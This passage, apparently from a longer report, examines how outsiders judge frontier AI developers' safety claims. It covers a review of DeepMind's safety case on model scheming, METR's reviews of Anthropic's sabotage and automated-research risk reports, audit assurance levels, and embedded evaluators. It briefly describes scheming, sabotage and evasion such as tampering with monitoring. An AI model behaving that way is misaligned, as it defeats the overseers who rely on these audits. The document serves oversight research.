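OpenAI probably also lost little by the cancellation. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so the company still had a new model to sell, and it hoped to use the same base model for further training. Under the earlier formula for weighing the two possible mistakes, a company that loses little by waiting should demand high confidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal part of business. The 11-day halt to training is better evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety, since OpenAI says the halt hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom.

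### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dealt with "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. The argument has a simple structure:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming.
  - To do so, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. *Evidence: published research and an analysis of possible threats.*
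  - Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other. *Evidence: tests on simplified tasks.*

If both supporting claims are true, the conclusion follows. But the tests support only the second claim, so the argument could fail even if the tests were flawless.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using a method called Assurance 2.0. Barrett had earlier tried the method on an argument about cyberattacks, and this time the team included Robin Bloomfield, who had helped develop it. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, working mostly from public documents. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft.

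The reviewers called the main claim clear, the structure easy to follow and the tests thoughtful, and they commended Google DeepMind for making the tests public. The developer had also been unusually open about some possible objections to its own argument.

Many of the gaps they found were in the description of what the safety case was about. The reviewers couldn't establish what any of the main terms in the usual definition of a safety case meant here:

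- **Acceptably safe.** Google DeepMind didn't define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion or 100 to 1,000 deaths in one incident.
- **The system.** It was unclear whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- **The setting.** The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a research team or a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Gmail.
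- **The use.** The reviewers couldn't tell whether the argument covered harm from a user's misuse combined with scheming, or harm from ordinary mistakes.

They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. It should be judged more strictly if it was used for a release, because someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs a definition that could be left for later in a research paper.

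The reviewers wanted to know how long the conclusion would remain valid. The safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, but Google DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve that ability because it makes a model more useful. The reviewers asked for a supporting argument that specifies which results would make the conclusion invalid. The EU's Code of Practice includes a similar request to developers.

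The reviewers next examined the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees stops all but the most skilled people from doing such damage. It labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of general reasoning. They offered two counterexamples that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

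The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures don't disprove the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. Knight Capital lost less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm. Both failures were also accidents, while Google DeepMind's claim was about a model that deliberately works against its developer. In the language of defeaters, the CrowdStrike failure still undercuts the claim, because it shows that a single change can pass through a company's controls and cause billions of dollars of damage.

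Two of the reviewers also tried to calculate how strongly the test results supported the claims. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but the numbers themselves were not directly useful. Barrett had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier trial.

The reviewers had so little access that they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had failed to do a piece of work or had done it without publishing it. For example, they saw no list of hazards and no analysis of how much rigour the risk called for, but both may exist inside the company. This is a good reason for developers to publish more, but it also makes the review better evidence about the published safety case than about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

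### What METR accepted and what it didn't

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments with much better access. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received both the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's report, so it could judge whether the redactions misled the public.

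METR next reviewed the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and again saw the full text and other material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but thought some parts needed more analysis.

The report changed during that review. Anthropic dated one version 11 February and gave METR another on 3 March. METR published a separate review of each, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) expected the public version to match the second "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording", and promised a further review if later changes affected its opinion. This is good practice because readers can tell which version each judgement is about. Regulators had no similar help in keeping track of revisions to Boeing's MCAS software.

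METR was less satisfied with another argument about the same model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR saw additional non-public material but concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR held this view even in its updated review, which accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make.

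A conclusion can be true even if the published argument for it is weak, so METR's finding doesn't mean that the risk was high. The finding does make METR's other reviews more informative, because an outsider learns little from a reviewer's approval, or a regulator's acceptance of a safety report, if it is always given. METR accepted Anthropic's assessment of sabotage in 2025 and rejected the support for Anthropic's claim about automated research in 2026, which suggests that METR was judging the arguments on their merits.

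According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, has been able to request such a review since version 3.2 of the policy in April 2026, and must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review for the company's August 2026 risk report. He thought it should request one at least for the next report.

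### Following one claim to its evidence

The claim about automated research shows how far an outsider can follow a developer's argument. Anthropic has released newer models than Claude Opus 4.6, but this one is a good choice because METR has examined the argument too. Several documents bear on its safety:

| Document | What it contributes | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026 | The rules for risk reports | The rules |
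| Risk report, February 2026 | The claim that the risk from automated research is very low | The public argument |
| System card, February 2026 | Test results and a survey of staff | The reported results |
| Sabotage risk report, February 2026, later revised | An argument about a different risk | The public version |
| Non-public material | Further information for METR | Nothing directly |
| METR's reviews, March and May 2026 | A judgement on each risk report | METR's published reasoning |

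The claim is easy to trace back to the policy, because it appears in the February risk report and the policy calls for such reports. But "very low" is imprecise. One reader could take it to mean one chance in 100 and another one in a million, and the two readings would need very different evidence to support them.

The closest public evidence is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that the tests could no longer rule out the level of ability that worried the company. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

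The argument is weaker here. Even if the 16 were a random sample of the company's staff, a result of zero out of 16 would show only that fewer than about 17 per cent of staff disagreed, with 95 per cent confidence. More importantly, the claim is about research in any field, while the survey asked about a job at an AI company. A model could be a poor substitute for an AI researcher but still speed up dangerous work in biology. The survey can't show why its result for one kind of research would apply to the rest, so the argument needs another step.

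Outsiders also can't see the non-public material. METR had more access, and its reviews are the best substitute for seeing the evidence. But METR had reviewed changes that Anthropic was still expected to publish, so careful readers have to compare the final text with the one METR described. METR (2026) again promised on its May page to update its review if the differences mattered.

The last problem is with the argument itself. METR had access to more evidence than the public and still found the conclusion inadequately supported. An outsider who follows the claim to METR's review and trusts METR should therefore treat the claim as not yet shown. To fix this, Anthropic would need to add evidence or make a more modest claim, not just improve the cross-references.

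A newer model needs new evidence of safety. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but its August risk report covers events only up to 15 July. By the launch, Anthropic had also updated its policy to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The August report could support a claim about Opus 5.5 only if Anthropic showed that the new model was no more dangerous than the models the report covered.

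## Who should judge the evidence, and how independently?

Two competent people can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence about an AI model, without either making a mistake, if they are asked different questions. The model that scored 52 per cent on a test of weapons skills was below its developer's limit of 60, so an auditor hired to check whether the developer followed its own framework would pass it. A biologist hired to check whether the model could help an attacker might not, because users had raised the scores of earlier models by about ten points after release. Their conclusions also depend on how hard they look, and perhaps on whether they hope to work for the developer again.

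### Two levels of audit assurance

Auditors have standard wording for how thoroughly they checked a claim. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for auditing anything other than past accounts, distinguishes two levels. For reasonable assurance (a term the NRC uses differently), the auditor does enough work to make the risk of passing a materially wrong claim "acceptably low", then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything found suggests the claim is wrong.

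Suppose a developer claims that it ran every test its framework requires before releasing a model. Following the standard's definitions, an auditor could write:

- *Reasonable assurance:* "In our opinion, the developer ran every required test before it released the model."
- *Limited assurance:* "Based on the work we did and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer left out a required test."

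The second version sounds almost as reassuring as the first, but it can rest on very little. Suppose that one in 20 of the developer's test records is false. An auditor who checks ten records at random will find nothing wrong with probability

0.95^10 ≈ 60 per cent,

while one who checks 60 records will find nothing wrong with probability

0.95^60 ≈ 5 per cent.

Either auditor could truthfully report that nothing had come to their attention, so the reader needs to know how many records each one checked. The standard sets no percentage for either level of assurance. It requires only that limited assurance raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

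If an auditor can't get enough evidence for either level of assurance, and a qualified conclusion wouldn't solve the problem, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. Apollo Research did something similar when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

Every audit under ISAE 3000 needs criteria against which the auditor judges the evidence. If the criterion is the developer's own framework, the auditor can give reasonable assurance that the developer followed it, even if the framework is bad. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should verify a company's claims and also compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice. Much of that best practice is still unsettled for frontier AI, so a verdict on adequacy depends heavily on the auditor's own opinion, which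 makes it more important who chooses the auditor.

A correct finding can also mislead if the auditor examined the wrong thing. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. The company may change a filter after the audit, or guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

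### Four levels for AI audits

Miles Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. He and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much readers should trust an audit.

| Level | Time and access | Should detect | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
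| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Negligence; favourable results picked from many | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
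| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 in January 2026 as "the peak of current practices". They recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1, that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, resembles limited assurance. For AAL-2, the auditors confirm that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release procedure.

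Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two highest levels, so claims about what those audits would detect are predictions. The costs are loose estimates. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies bought more of it. The levels would still help a reader who now sees only that a model has had an "independent evaluation".

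### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices and can see both how the company builds a model and how the finished model behaves. In September 2026 Amodei promised such evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

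Anthropic's first choice for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation work. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of their conditions is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer.

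Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation. Accenture's experience of how companies use AI should help it find problems that a laboratory would miss. But reporting a serious one would mean criticising a product that its own colleagues help customers adopt.

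METR has more freedom. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Days later, Anthropic announced terms under which it can't veto METR's findings, according to a later Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The fear of leaks has some basis. METR has disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

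In November OpenAI agreed pilots with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms at the two companies differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff; roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
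| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

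Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because a model can do damage inside a company, or through the company's own tests, long before its release. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the managers will see them, but the public will learn least about the newest models.

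### Who can speak, and who pays

Documents show what a company decided, but an evaluator often has to ask employees why. Apollo can talk only to OpenAI employees whom the company selects, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If one in 20 employees knew of a problem, an evaluator who interviewed 20 at random would have a 64 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knew, but nobody can calculate that chance when the company picks the 20.

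Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also lets it keep an accurate account out of the report. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October, some employees may decide it is safer to tell an evaluator very little. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would help only if the company could not work out who said what.

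Financial independence is easier to arrange. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing resources and workspace. METR also reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, though Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

An assessor that refuses a fee has one less reason to be lenient, but the developer still controls access. Transluce hopes to carry out a deeper assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, and the details are not final. An assessor in that position might naturally worry about how a harsh first report could affect those plans. The open letter therefore calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

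The companies have settled the terms of a first round, but not what an evaluator can insist on or who should pay in the long run. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for access or reporting and no established funding system.

### Rivals as testers and a standards body

OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed testing each other's models. A legally binding agreement would let each company query the other's commercial models without keeping the data, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). The companies had not finalized the agreement by 22 September.

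If two AI companies evaluated each other's models, few people would be better qualified to do it than their staff, and each company would have a commercial reason to find faults. But each would also know that the other could retaliate with a harsh report. If they could test only each other's commercial models, they would learn nothing about the internal ones or about how the other company makes decisions.

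OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under the oversight of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies planned to start their body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

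According to Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planned body would support testing by outsiders before models are released, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether the body would test models itself. Some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to competitors, especially those who publish their models' weights.

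Common standards could make audits easier to compare and stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The risk is that the companies being audited would help decide who is qualified to audit them. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, was among the people being discussed as scientific advisers, and METR might itself need the new body's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

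### Inspectors who can refuse permission

The NRC employs its own engineers, and an applicant who can't satisfy it doesn't get a licence to run a nuclear plant. The published terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR, Apollo and Transluce don't let them stop a training run or a release. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does.

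In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right that six people have to choose what to read, but with employee-level access they can still learn far more than they could from outside.

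A state inspectorate can be short of staff too, as the FAA was when it delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders doubt that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the government, has enough expertise or money. Those insiders may prefer a body of their own, but the government would still have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts.

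The money should be easier to find. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. A public body could use a levy on developers to pay for these audits and choose the evaluators itself. Brundage and colleagues already require that someone other than the audited company fund an AAL-3 audit.

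Officials are independent of the developer but not of politics, and in June they restricted models without publishing a test. It would therefore make sense for embedded evaluators to examine the evidence and publish as much as they can, and for an inspectorate with published criteria to decide whether the developer can go ahead.

This would also make the dispute over redactions less important. An evaluator has influence mainly through publishing its findings, so every redaction weakens it, while an inspector can read a trade secret, keep it confidential and still refuse permission. OpenAI has already agreed that its board's committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. If an inspectorate received them too, someone outside the company could act on the results for internal-only models.
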